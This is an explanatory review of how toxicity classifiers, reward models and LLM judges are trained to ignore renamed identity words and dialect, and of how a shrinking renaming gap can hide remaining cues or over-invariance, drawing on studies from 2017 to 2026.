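# Training safety classifiers and reward models to ignore renamed words: real robustness or a hidden cue

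## What it means for a grader to ignore renaming

An automatic grader is a program that takes a text and returns a label or a score. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as toxic and non-toxic. A guard model is a classifier that labels a language model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A reward model gives each answer a number, and developers use those numbers to train another model or to choose among its outputs. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade text. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes the judge as receiving one or two texts with an instruction and returning a label from a small fixed set.

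A grader can change its verdict when someone changes a word that should make no difference. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested a toxicity classifier that scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. A forum that deletes everything above 0.8 would delete the first comment and keep the second. This probably happens because the classifier learns to treat a name as evidence of hostility if it often appears in hostile sentences in the training data. When they put the names of controversial public figures into real online comments, they estimated that the verdict could flip on roughly 10 to 40% of the comments labeled toxic, depending on the threshold.

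A name that works this way is a cue, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Developers often respond by training the grader to give the same output whichever name appears. But a grader can do this without judging any better than before.

Large language models have become better at ignoring names. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave eleven models pairs of decision cases, such as a job application from "James Smith" and the same one from "Jamal Washington". Demographic swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, compared with 5.8% for swaps of a source's prestige and 5.0% for positive or negative rephrasing. They estimated the noise level at about 5%, using control pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym. But a synonym swap shouldn't affect a decision either, so the result means only that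 a name now moves these models no more than replacing "significant" with "substantial" does. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example of wording that still changed a verdict. Claude Haiku judged an agent that had tried to scrape a competitor's prices without checking the terms of service, and its verdict was unsafe when the policy used "must not" but safe when the same policy used "is prohibited from".

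### A set of renamings and a tolerance

Renaming here covers any replacement of surface tokens (names, identity words, variables, phrasings) under which the correct verdict should stay the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, supply the standard definition. Let x be a text, f(x) the grader's output, and Φ(x) the set of renamed versions of x. The grader has renaming invariance, with tolerance ε, if for every input x

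|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x).

In their case, Φ(x) contains every version of the comment x made by swapping one identity word on a fixed list for another. If the comment has no such word, Φ(x) is empty. The same formula works for variable names in code or paraphrases of an answer, with only Φ changed.

Researchers usually report the renaming gap, which is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over Φ(x) and then over all inputs that have renamed versions. This is a looser standard than the condition itself. Suppose a comment has 34 renamed versions, one of which changes the score by 0.9 while the rest don't change it. The gap for that comment is only 0.026, even though the verdict reverses for one name. Near the threshold, a shift of just 0.02 can also flip a label. Some studies therefore measure the share of pairs whose verdict changes, instead of averaging score differences.

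Choosing Φ is hard because an edit that looks harmless can change the correct verdict. Garg and colleagues point to the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a common insult. Prabhakaran and colleagues give "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". A grader that treated the two sentences in such a pair alike would be wrong, so Φ has to exclude these pairs, and a word list alone can't identify them. Intuition seems unreliable too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, padded scientific claims with filler such as "as is well known", intending to leave the content unchanged. For 67.4% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences, a majority of their three human annotators found that the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. What belongs in Φ also depends on what the grader is judging. A shift from formal to casual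 wording should not affect a verdict on how well a claim fits its evidence, but it may well affect a verdict on tone.

### Four routes to invariance

Masking replaces every listed name with one placeholder before the text reaches the grader, so the gap on the listed words is always zero.

Augmentation adds renamed copies of the training examples, each with the same label as its original. This is meant to teach the grader that the name doesn't affect the label, but it doesn't force the grader to give an example and its renamed copy the same output.

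A consistency loss does push the outputs together, by adding a penalty to the training objective. In the version of Garg and colleagues the grader minimises the sum, over all training texts, of

J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary error against the label y, g(x) is the raw score before its conversion into a probability, x′ is a randomly drawn renamed version, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For reward models x′ can be a paraphrase.

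The fourth route is an architecture designed to keep names from affecting the output. One design averages the grader's output over all renamed versions of the input. In another, used by Basu and Chakraborty, a language model reads the input, including the names, and fills in a form with the facts that bear on the decision. A fixed rule then decides using only the form, which contains no names. Across nine models this cut flips by a median of 49%, but for GPT-5.2 flips rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model filled in the form inconsistently.

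### Why the condition is weak

Suppose that one of these routes has worked perfectly and ε is zero. Sort all texts into families, each consisting of a text and all its renamed versions, and let m(x) be whatever the members of a family have in common, such as the comment with a blank where the name stood. The grader now returns one constant value on each family, and therefore has the form

f(x) = h(m(x))

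for some function h. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) gives this result in general form and calls m a maximal invariant. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove a causal counterpart: a predictor is invariant to an attribute exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. Neither result puts any restriction on h.

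A classifier that ignores renaming can still label texts in many wrong ways. Take forty comments, each of which could contain any of fifty names. A yes-or-no classifier can label the resulting 2,000 texts in 2^2000 ways. Invariance cuts the number to 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and exactly one of those labellings is correct on every comment. Training on the labels has to narrow down the rest, and it favours any feature that correlates with the label and survives renaming. In *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026) marked one class of images with a bright patch in the centre and the other with patches in the four corners. Rotations and reflections don't alter these marks. All four of their models, including the two built to ignore rotations and reflections, learned the marks and fell to chance level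 without them.

In text, the features to worry about are proxies, which go along with a hidden cue and can take its place. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a data set acquires associations that make a proxy predictive. One is a common cause. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, a classifier of helpful reviews may come to rely on cheerfulness. The other is selection. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, then genre predicts the rating inside the data set whether or not it does outside.

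One remedy is to include the proxies in Φ as well, changing everything in the text that would have been different had the group been different. Garg and colleagues give an example of why single-word swaps fall short: the proper counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", and masking only "Christians" leaves "church" as a clue. But Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function that is exactly invariant to an attribute can use only variables that the attribute does not influence. If the attribute influences everything, the function must be constant. The theorem concerns exact invariance, and a tolerance above zero is presumably less restrictive. Still, it suggests that although a narrow Φ leaves the proxies usable, a very wide one may leave the grader little to judge by.

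### Forty harmless comments

In an invented example, 40 harmless comments mention the same group by name, and a classifier flags all of them because it reacts to the name. If someone replaces the name with that of a group the classifier does not react to, all 40 verdicts flip. With verdicts scored as 0 or 1, the gap between the original and renamed comments is 1.

Classifier B ignores the name but reacts to markers of a dialect that people who mentioned this group often used in the training data. It flags the 36 of the forty comments that contain such a marker. Classifier C flags nothing, not even threats. Classifier D responds to whether a comment does harm, so it flags none of the forty.

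Two further tests separate them. One deletes the dialect marker wherever it occurs, and the other turns each comment into a threat while keeping its name and dialect.

| Classifier | Renaming gap | Flags, original comments | Flags, marker deleted | Flags, comments turned into threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

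B, C and D all have a gap of 0. A developer who trained A into B would see the gap fall from 1 to 0 and could report that the problem was completely fixed, even though B still flags comments from 36 of the 40 writers. C would look even better because it raises no false alarms, but it also fails to flag harmful comments, which a developer would miss without testing it on one.

Only D is robust, because its verdict depends on what the label is about and so survives renaming. B shows cue-hiding, in which invariance stops the grader from using one cue but the verdict still depends on proxies or other cues. C shows over-invariance, which means giving the same output even when a change of wording changes the correct verdict. Real graders will mostly be mixtures. For example, a classifier can respond to threats and also rely on the dialect marker.

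C is an extreme case, but milder forms of over-invariance are common. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to many that are relevant. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured how training against the first error affects the second in text models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The training randomly replaced words with synonyms. Afterwards, one attack searched for a synonym swap that changed the model's answer, and another searched for an antonym swap that left it unchanged. For the language model BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed near 84%, so the usual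 test did not reveal the damage. The 56% may overstate the initial over-invariance, because an antonym does not always change the right answer. Even so, most of the over-invariance was evidently there before the training, which added 7 percentage points for BERT and 11 for the related model RoBERTa (from 56% to 67%).

### What the gap leaves out

The opposite of over-invariance is sensitivity, which means that a grader changes its output when the correct verdict changes. In the study with the padded claims, Chen and colleagues score invariance and sensitivity separately, each from 0 to 1, and prove that every combination is possible. A constant grader like C scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and a grader that flips at any edit scores the reverse. Sensitivity alone is therefore no better a guide than invariance alone, and a plain average gives both useless graders 0.5.

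They then tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that should not matter, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed 21% of verdicts, and extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5%. Overclaiming in science is very different from toxicity or dangerous requests, so these figures should not be applied to guard models. But they do show that graders of a widely used kind can score high on invariance and very poorly on sensitivity. Some test suites now measure both. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, pairs paraphrases and layout changes with rewrites that clearly violate the grading rubric.

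Even the pair of scores can miss cue-hiding. A classifier that flags every threat and also every comment with the dialect marker would score perfectly on both coordinates if the test comments lacked the marker. To catch it, a tester has to suspect the marker and remove it, or include enough comments from people who write that way and count the false alarms. A held-out renaming, meaning a word or type of substitution that the developers kept out of training, separately tests whether the invariance extends beyond the list that produced it. A fall in the gap therefore never shows by itself whether the training produced B, C or D.

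## Identity words in toxicity classifiers

In 2018, Garg and colleagues at Google trained a toxicity classifier that estimated a 0.98 probability that "Some people are gay" was toxic and a 0.02 probability for "Some people are straight." Both sentences are harmless and only one word differs, so the classifier must have treated the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

### Where the association came from

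Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had already traced this fault to the training data. They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic, these figures imply that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that flagged all of them would have been right more often than wrong. For "atheist", the same calculation gives about 9%, which is no higher than for comments in general.

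Dixon and colleagues tried to remove the association by changing the data. For the words with the most lopsided counts, they added a total of 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, until comments containing each word were no more likely to be toxic than comments in the whole data set. They balanced each range of comment lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, they trained a second network with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

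To test the networks, they made 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by filling templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" with identity words. They then added up the gaps between each word's false alarm rate and the overall rate. Balancing cut this sum by 29%, while the random passages raised it by 5%, so the balancing itself seems to have caused the improvement, although most of the unevenness remained. The balanced network could also still tell toxic templates from harmless ones, which even error rates alone would not show, since a classifier that flags nothing has them too. Its AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the templates and stayed at about 0.96 on ordinary comments.

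### Three remedies that use a word list

Balancing weakens the cue in the data but doesn't require the classifier to treat any two words alike. Garg and colleagues tried three methods that directly aim for equal treatment, and all three need a list of identity words.

The first is masking, which they call blindness. It turns "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" into the same string, but the classifier can still detect that the comment mentions an identity.

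The second is counterfactual augmentation. Each renamed copy keeps the label of its original, so the training data includes more harmless comments containing "gay" but also more toxic ones containing "straight".

The third method, counterfactual logit pairing, uses the consistency loss given earlier. For each comment x and a random renamed version x′, it adds λ |g(x) − g(x′)| to the ordinary error J. Here g(x) is the logit, a raw score that can be any number, which the network converts into a probability, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))).

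The weight λ sets how much a difference between the scores for two words adds to the loss, compared with a wrong verdict. If a harmless comment scores 0.98 with "gay" and 0.02 with "straight", the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary error for scoring the comment at 0.98 is 3.9. With λ at 0.05, the penalty for the difference is 0.39, a tenth of that error. With λ at 5, it is 39, ten times the error, so scoring the two words differently adds far more to the loss than misjudging the comment. The penalty is zero whether both scores are 0.98 or both are 0.02, so only J pushes the network toward the correct score.

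### Words on the list and words off it

Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and took 50 identity terms from the list of Dixon and colleagues. They randomly split the 47 single-word terms into 35 for training and 12 held out. They used the other three terms, each two words long, only in evaluation because word-for-word masking cannot handle them in training. Each classifier was a small convolutional network, which picks up short patterns of words, and they averaged the results over ten training runs.

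They measured the renaming gap on comments from a different internet forum, where identity words were more common. They used only comments of ten words or fewer, because a swap in a longer text more often produces nonsense, and they reported harmless and toxic comments separately. The first two columns below give the gap on harmless comments. The third gives the average difference between identity words in the share of harmless comments that the classifier passes, and the fourth gives the average difference in the share of toxic comments that it catches.

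| Training | Gap, 35 training words | Gap, 12 held-out words | Difference in harmless comments passed | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
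| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

With λ at 5, pairing cut the gap by 99% on words used in training and by 16% on held-out words. Blindness cut it by 100% and 1%, respectively. Garg and colleagues conclude that pairing generalises better than blindness, and these figures support that, though the advantage is small. Oddly, a weak penalty left a smaller gap on held-out words (0.078) than a medium one (0.084), so some of these differences may be noise.

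Blindness did nothing for unlisted words because it never replaces them. Pairing seems to have taught the network mostly that these 35 words are interchangeable, although it could in principle have taught something general about names of groups. A network stores each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the similarity of two embeddings can be measured on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average similarity between pairs of identity words was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.87 after pairing, so the network had come close to masking the words by itself. A developer who tested only on the training words would have reported almost complete success, but testing on the 12 held-out words was enough to show otherwise.

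Augmentation hardly worked even on the listed words. After augmentation, "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82, while "Some people are straight" scored 0.11. The gap on harmless template sentences grew from 0.180 to 0.226.

The scores of single sentences also show where the verdicts ended up once they were equal:

| Sentence | Baseline | Blindness | Pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
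| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Garg and colleagues counted a sentence as toxic if it scored above 0.5. At that threshold, the baseline wrongly flagged one of the four sentences with a listed word, and the masked classifier wrongly flagged all four. The placeholder had probably picked up the associations of every word it replaced, including those that appeared most often in abuse. The placeholder alone scored 0.54, whereas single identity words averaged 0.12 in the paired network. These are only four very short sentences, and the masked classifier passed more harmless comments than the baseline did on the wider set of forum comments with identity words. Still, despite its perfect renaming gap, it did worse than the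 baseline on the kind of sentence that had exposed the problem.

Masking also created a new difference between the "straight" and "Christian" sentences. The baseline scored them almost alike, at 0.02 and 0.04, but after masking only the "straight" sentence was over the threshold, because "Christian" was not on the list. The definition of the gap suggests that it compares words only with others from the same list. If so, neither the gap on training words nor the one on held-out words includes this pair. A fuller test would also swap listed words for unlisted ones.

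### When the word changes the right verdict

When swapping one identity word for another changes the correct verdict, Garg and colleagues call the result an asymmetric counterfactual. This can happen when a comment invokes a stereotype about only one group or attacks an especially vulnerable group. Under blindness, the classifier must treat both versions of the comment the same way, because it receives them as identical text.

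Garg and colleagues expected most of these cases to begin with a toxic comment. If a comment is toxic only because of the group it names, naming most other groups instead will make it harmless, so the two versions deserve different verdicts. Most swaps in a harmless comment will leave it harmless. They therefore applied the pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments in one version of the network, hoping that it could still tell groups apart in toxic ones. They note that some swaps do make a harmless comment toxic. For example, a harmless mention of "black power" may become toxic if "white" replaces "black".

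The restriction failed for a different reason. The gap on toxic comments was 0.241 in the baseline, 0.010 with ordinary pairing at λ = 1, and 0.029 with the restricted version. Nobody knows how large this gap ought to be, since many swaps in toxic comments are perfectly symmetric, but 0.029 leaves very little room for distinctions between groups. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty on harmless comments pulled the identity words together everywhere, because the network uses the same embedding for a word wherever it occurs. The average similarity of these embeddings reached 0.81 at λ = 5. When two words have nearly the same embedding, the later layers have little information to distinguish them in any context. The restricted version did not help on held-out words either, where its gap was 0.095 against the baseline's 0.091.

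They then compared the strongest pairing's errors with the baseline's. Among test comments with identity words, the paired network missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the authors judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, and none of the 20 did. Those 27 are the clearest evidence of over-invariance in the experiment, because whether they were toxic depended on which group they named, and the network had learned to ignore that. The paper attributes a large part of the loss to such cases, but the other 56 were not asymmetric. A plausible explanation is that the baseline had caught many of these only because an identity word pushed a borderline score over 0.5, and that the paired network removed this effect without getting better at recognising the abuse. If so, part of the baseline's success in catching toxic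 comments came from the same cue as its false alarms.

The two right-hand columns of the first table fit this account. Blindness and strong pairing roughly halved the differences between groups in how often harmless comments passed, but widened the differences in how often toxic comments were caught, from 0.082 to more than 0.11. Presumably some groups attract abuse that a classifier can recognise only if it knows the target. Even if swapping identity words doesn't change a classifier's output, its error rates can still differ between groups. Garg and colleagues give the example of two identity words that never occur in the same contexts, where a classifier could ignore which word is present and still judge correctly only in the first word's contexts.

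None of this showed up in AUC on the public test set, the usual measure of quality, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. Most comments in that set probably contain no identity word, so even a serious change in how the network handles those words would barely change AUC. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that a masked classifier can still discriminate through other signals that accompany an identity word, such as the writer's dialect, and their tests on held-out words cannot detect that.

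### Choosing which swaps to enforce

These were small networks from 2018, and the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Deciding which swaps should leave the verdict unchanged is still difficult.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to select the swaps. If a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" fits in the same place but "women" does not, and with "women" the post may no longer be hate speech of the same kind. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each sentence with each of 77 group words, and the pairing penalty applies only to swaps that are at least as probable as the original. The method relies on GPT-2 having learned the stereotypes, so that it assigns a stereotyped sentence a lower probability when the sentence names another group.

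They fine-tuned BERT, a much larger network than those of 2018, on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with a lot of hate speech. They measured quality by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. Masking lowered F1 from 73.3 to 71.2 on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on Stormfront. Pairing on all swaps of non-hateful posts, the restriction that Garg and colleagues had tried, gave 70.0 and 77.6. Pairing on the swaps that GPT-2 selected gave 73.3 and 82.0. The choice of swaps appears to matter, though perhaps less than the Stormfront figure suggests, because replacing group words with random words also raised F1 there, to 80.6.

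The human check on the selection was less encouraging. Three annotators from the research team saw a post with two possible swaps and chose the one that better preserved its hatefulness and plausibility. They agreed with GPT-2's choice 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The invariance may also have spread beyond the chosen pairs, as it had in 2018. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the classifier trained on Gab posts on a separate collection of stereotyped sentences, where the group often matters. Swapping the group moved the raw score by 2.22 before pairing, 0.76 after pairing on all swaps of non-hateful posts, and 0.75 after pairing on the selected ones. They count the lower number as an improvement, but by their own argument a classifier should sometimes treat these sentences differently, so the drop could reflect either fairness or over-invariance.

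People can instead judge which pairs of sentences deserve the same verdict. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a way to create such pairs by rewriting the demographic references in a sentence with GPT-3 and style transfer, and then to train a second classifier on people's judgments of them. But people disagree. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), machine learning practitioners compared how three toxicity classifiers responded to changes of identity words. Of these practitioners, 67% chose the classifier that was robust to the changes, and said that none of the sentences were toxic whichever group they named. Another 29% chose a classifier that was sensitive to the changes, and those who gave a reason thought identity words should affect the verdict. Any fixed list of permitted swaps would go against the judgment of one of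 these groups.

Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, went beyond single-word swaps by changing several words together, such as "Christian" and "Church", and used grammar checkers and language models to filter the results. On a Jigsaw data set of 226,235 comments, single-word swaps flipped the verdict on 3.11% of texts and multi-word swaps on 4.38%. Some increase was inevitable because the multi-word set includes all the single-word swaps, and a text counts as flipped if any one of its versions changes the verdict.

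Lohia then retrained the classifier on the flipped versions with their original labels, a form of augmentation. The flip rate under multi-word swaps fell from 4.55% to 2.77%, and accuracy fell by 3.2%. The word lists may explain part of the loss, since they pair "god" with "devil", "treated" with "mistreated" and "loser" with "winner". The method also finds words that drove the original classification and replaces them with their antonyms, so that "He is a polite white man" becomes "He is a rude white man" under the same label. This training teaches a toxicity classifier to ignore rudeness, a large part of what it is supposed to detect. Lohia reports no test on words outside the lists, so the lower flip rate may reflect little more than familiarity with the listed words, as it did for the 35 words of Garg and colleagues.

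### Names in the decisions of language models

In a 2026 study by Basu and Chakraborty, demographic swaps changed the models' decisions 2.2% of the time on average, which seemed to show that large language models now mostly ignore names. They wrote 3,000 short decision cases, 100 for each combination of ten domains and three kinds of swap. The domains included hiring, lending and content moderation. They tested eleven models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model read a case and its swapped version in separate prompts and chose from a fixed set of decisions.

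In this test, however, each model saw only ten cases per combination, or about 100 with a demographic swap. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on none of them and Qwen3-32B on 5%. Zero flips in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of 3 or 4%. For content moderation, the domain closest to toxicity, the flip rate across all eleven models was 4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 10.5%. Invented cases may also be too easy. When Basu and Chakraborty built 200 demographic pairs from real charges and prior records in a criminal justice data set, GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5%, versus 2.0% on the invented cases.

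They suggest that training with human feedback has largely removed the models' sensitivity to demographics, but did not test that explanation. They also measured only whether decisions changed, not whether the decisions were correct.

In Basu and Chakraborty's mitigation, the model fills in a form and a fixed rule makes the decision. This should carry over to unfamiliar names better than a word list does, because the rule never receives a name, but the model still reads the whole text when it fills in the form. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the form cut flips of all three kinds from 6.0% to 1.7%. Adjusting the form's instructions lowered the rate to 1.3%, a change from five flips to four in 300 cases. Basu and Chakraborty report no test on names held out during that adjustment. Although the average flip rate fell, the rate for positive or negative rephrasing in education rose from zero in the free-form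 test to 16.3% with the form.

### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw's toxicity classifiers reached the public through the Perspective API, a free service that has scored comments since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February.

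The problem with identity words persisted after the early fixes. Hartmann and colleagues cite later audits in which Perspective still flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, while it missed hate against marginalised groups. Outsiders could measure these differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the data or under what instructions. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every new version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A renaming gap measured on Perspective in one year may therefore be a poor guide to the model with the same name a year later.

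Perspective's errors may also have spread to other systems. Developers used it to filter toxic text out of language models' training data, and then to grade the models' outputs. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless mentions of a group, the filter removes them from the training data, and grading the outputs with the same classifier will not reveal the loss.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets so that researchers can continue to study Perspective. Those scores allow comparisons between existing texts, but a renaming test also needs a score for the renamed version. After December, researchers will be able to run that test on Perspective only if a data set in the archive already contains both versions. They can still test any word on Detoxify, the most used open alternative. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released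 for three public competitions, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias towards vulnerable minorities.

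## Hiding who wrote the text

Masking identity words can hide whom a comment mentions, but not who wrote it. Spelling, grammar, topics and favourite phrases carry information about a writer's age, gender, race or dialect, and no word list covers them all. Some developers who want a grader to ignore the writer therefore train it to discard this information after it processes the text, while others rewrite the text before grading.

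### An encoder trained against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to make a network discard the information while it learned an unrelated task on tweets. An encoder turns each tweet x into a list of numbers, h(x), and a classifier c predicts the task label y from that list. During training, an adversary also reads h(x) and tries to predict an attribute z of the writer, such as race. The adversary minimises its own error, L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and the classifier minimise

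L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's loss rises. A gradient-reversal layer between the two implements this. During training, gradients travel backwards from the error and determine how each weight changes. The layer passes h(x) to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ, so the encoder's weights change in the direction that increases the adversary's error. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

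One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg removed the emojis and mentions beforehand. Their race labels came from an earlier model that used the writer's location and choice of words, so the labels really separate tweets in African American English from tweets in standard American English. All the labels were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

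During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new network with the same design as the adversary, as a probe to predict the attribute from the trained encoder's output.

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
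| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the emoji task, adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race but only about a sixth of the information about gender. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7% for race instead of 56.0%.

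An adversary's accuracy of 50% therefore shows only that it failed against the encoder it was trained with. One likely reason the probe does better is that the encoder changes at every step of the adversary's training, so the adversary has to keep relearning, while the probe can train on a finished encoder for as long as it needs. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because probes also recovered the attributes with 58 to 64% accuracy on the training data. Rare words seem to contribute, since tweets that at least nine of ten probes classified correctly contained less common words. These words probably received too few updates for the encoder to neutralise them.

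Most of the leak came from the layer that combines the words in order. When Elazar and Goldberg combined that layer from an untreated encoder with the word embeddings of a treated one, the probe reached 67.8%, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination. Treating single words would therefore have missed much of the information.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once cut the probe's accuracy at predicting race in the emoji task to 54.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on the task from 67.4% without an adversary to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the task.

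### Dialect in toxicity detectors

Classifier B in the invented example ignored a group's name but reacted to a dialect. Real toxicity detectors react to dialect too. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on 86,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless test tweets in African American English.

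They first addressed lexical cues, meaning swear words and words for minority groups. They trained the classifier together with a simple helper model whose only input was how often swear words occurred. The helper accounted for whatever those words alone could predict, so training put less pressure on the classifier to learn it. They then discarded the helper. False alarms on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. But false alarms on tweets with neutral mentions of minority groups rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, perhaps because the classifier relied more on those mentions once swear words became less useful. With a helper that used all the listed words, the rate was 11.2%, which fits this explanation, although three training runs are too few to be sure.

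Zhou and colleagues did not test these two classifiers on dialect, so their results don't show whether treating lexical cues directly makes a detector rely more on dialect. The closest evidence comes from filtering the training data to keep only the third of the tweets that a model had found hardest to label correctly. This weakened the association of toxicity with both the listed words and the dialect. False alarms fell to 6.3% on mentions of minority groups and to 13.7% on African American English.

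They then ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their own race:

| Training | False alarms, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% | 5.37 |
| All tweets, with a helper that saw only dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% | 5.06 |
| Random third | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% | 4.96 |
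| Hardest third | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% | 5.31 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% | 3.67 |

Training on the hardest third of the data cut false alarms on the dialect by almost a fifth but left the difference between the two groups of authors nearly unchanged. Training on a random third left that difference slightly smaller. The classifier mostly just flagged fewer tweets from everyone. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison is based on the assumption that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

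Relabelling worked best. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into the English that white users typically write. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets this way. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. The method probably helped because the labels themselves were biased, and hiding a cue doesn't correct them. But some translations also dropped swear words, so part of the gain may come from greater tolerance of swearing. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English.

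It would also not be ideal for a classifier to be completely unaware of the writer's dialect. Zhou and colleagues note that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group uses it, and that annotators in earlier work rated tweets as less toxic when told the dialect. A classifier that cannot detect the dialect cannot adjust its ratings in this way, which is a form of over-invariance.

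### Dialect in reward models

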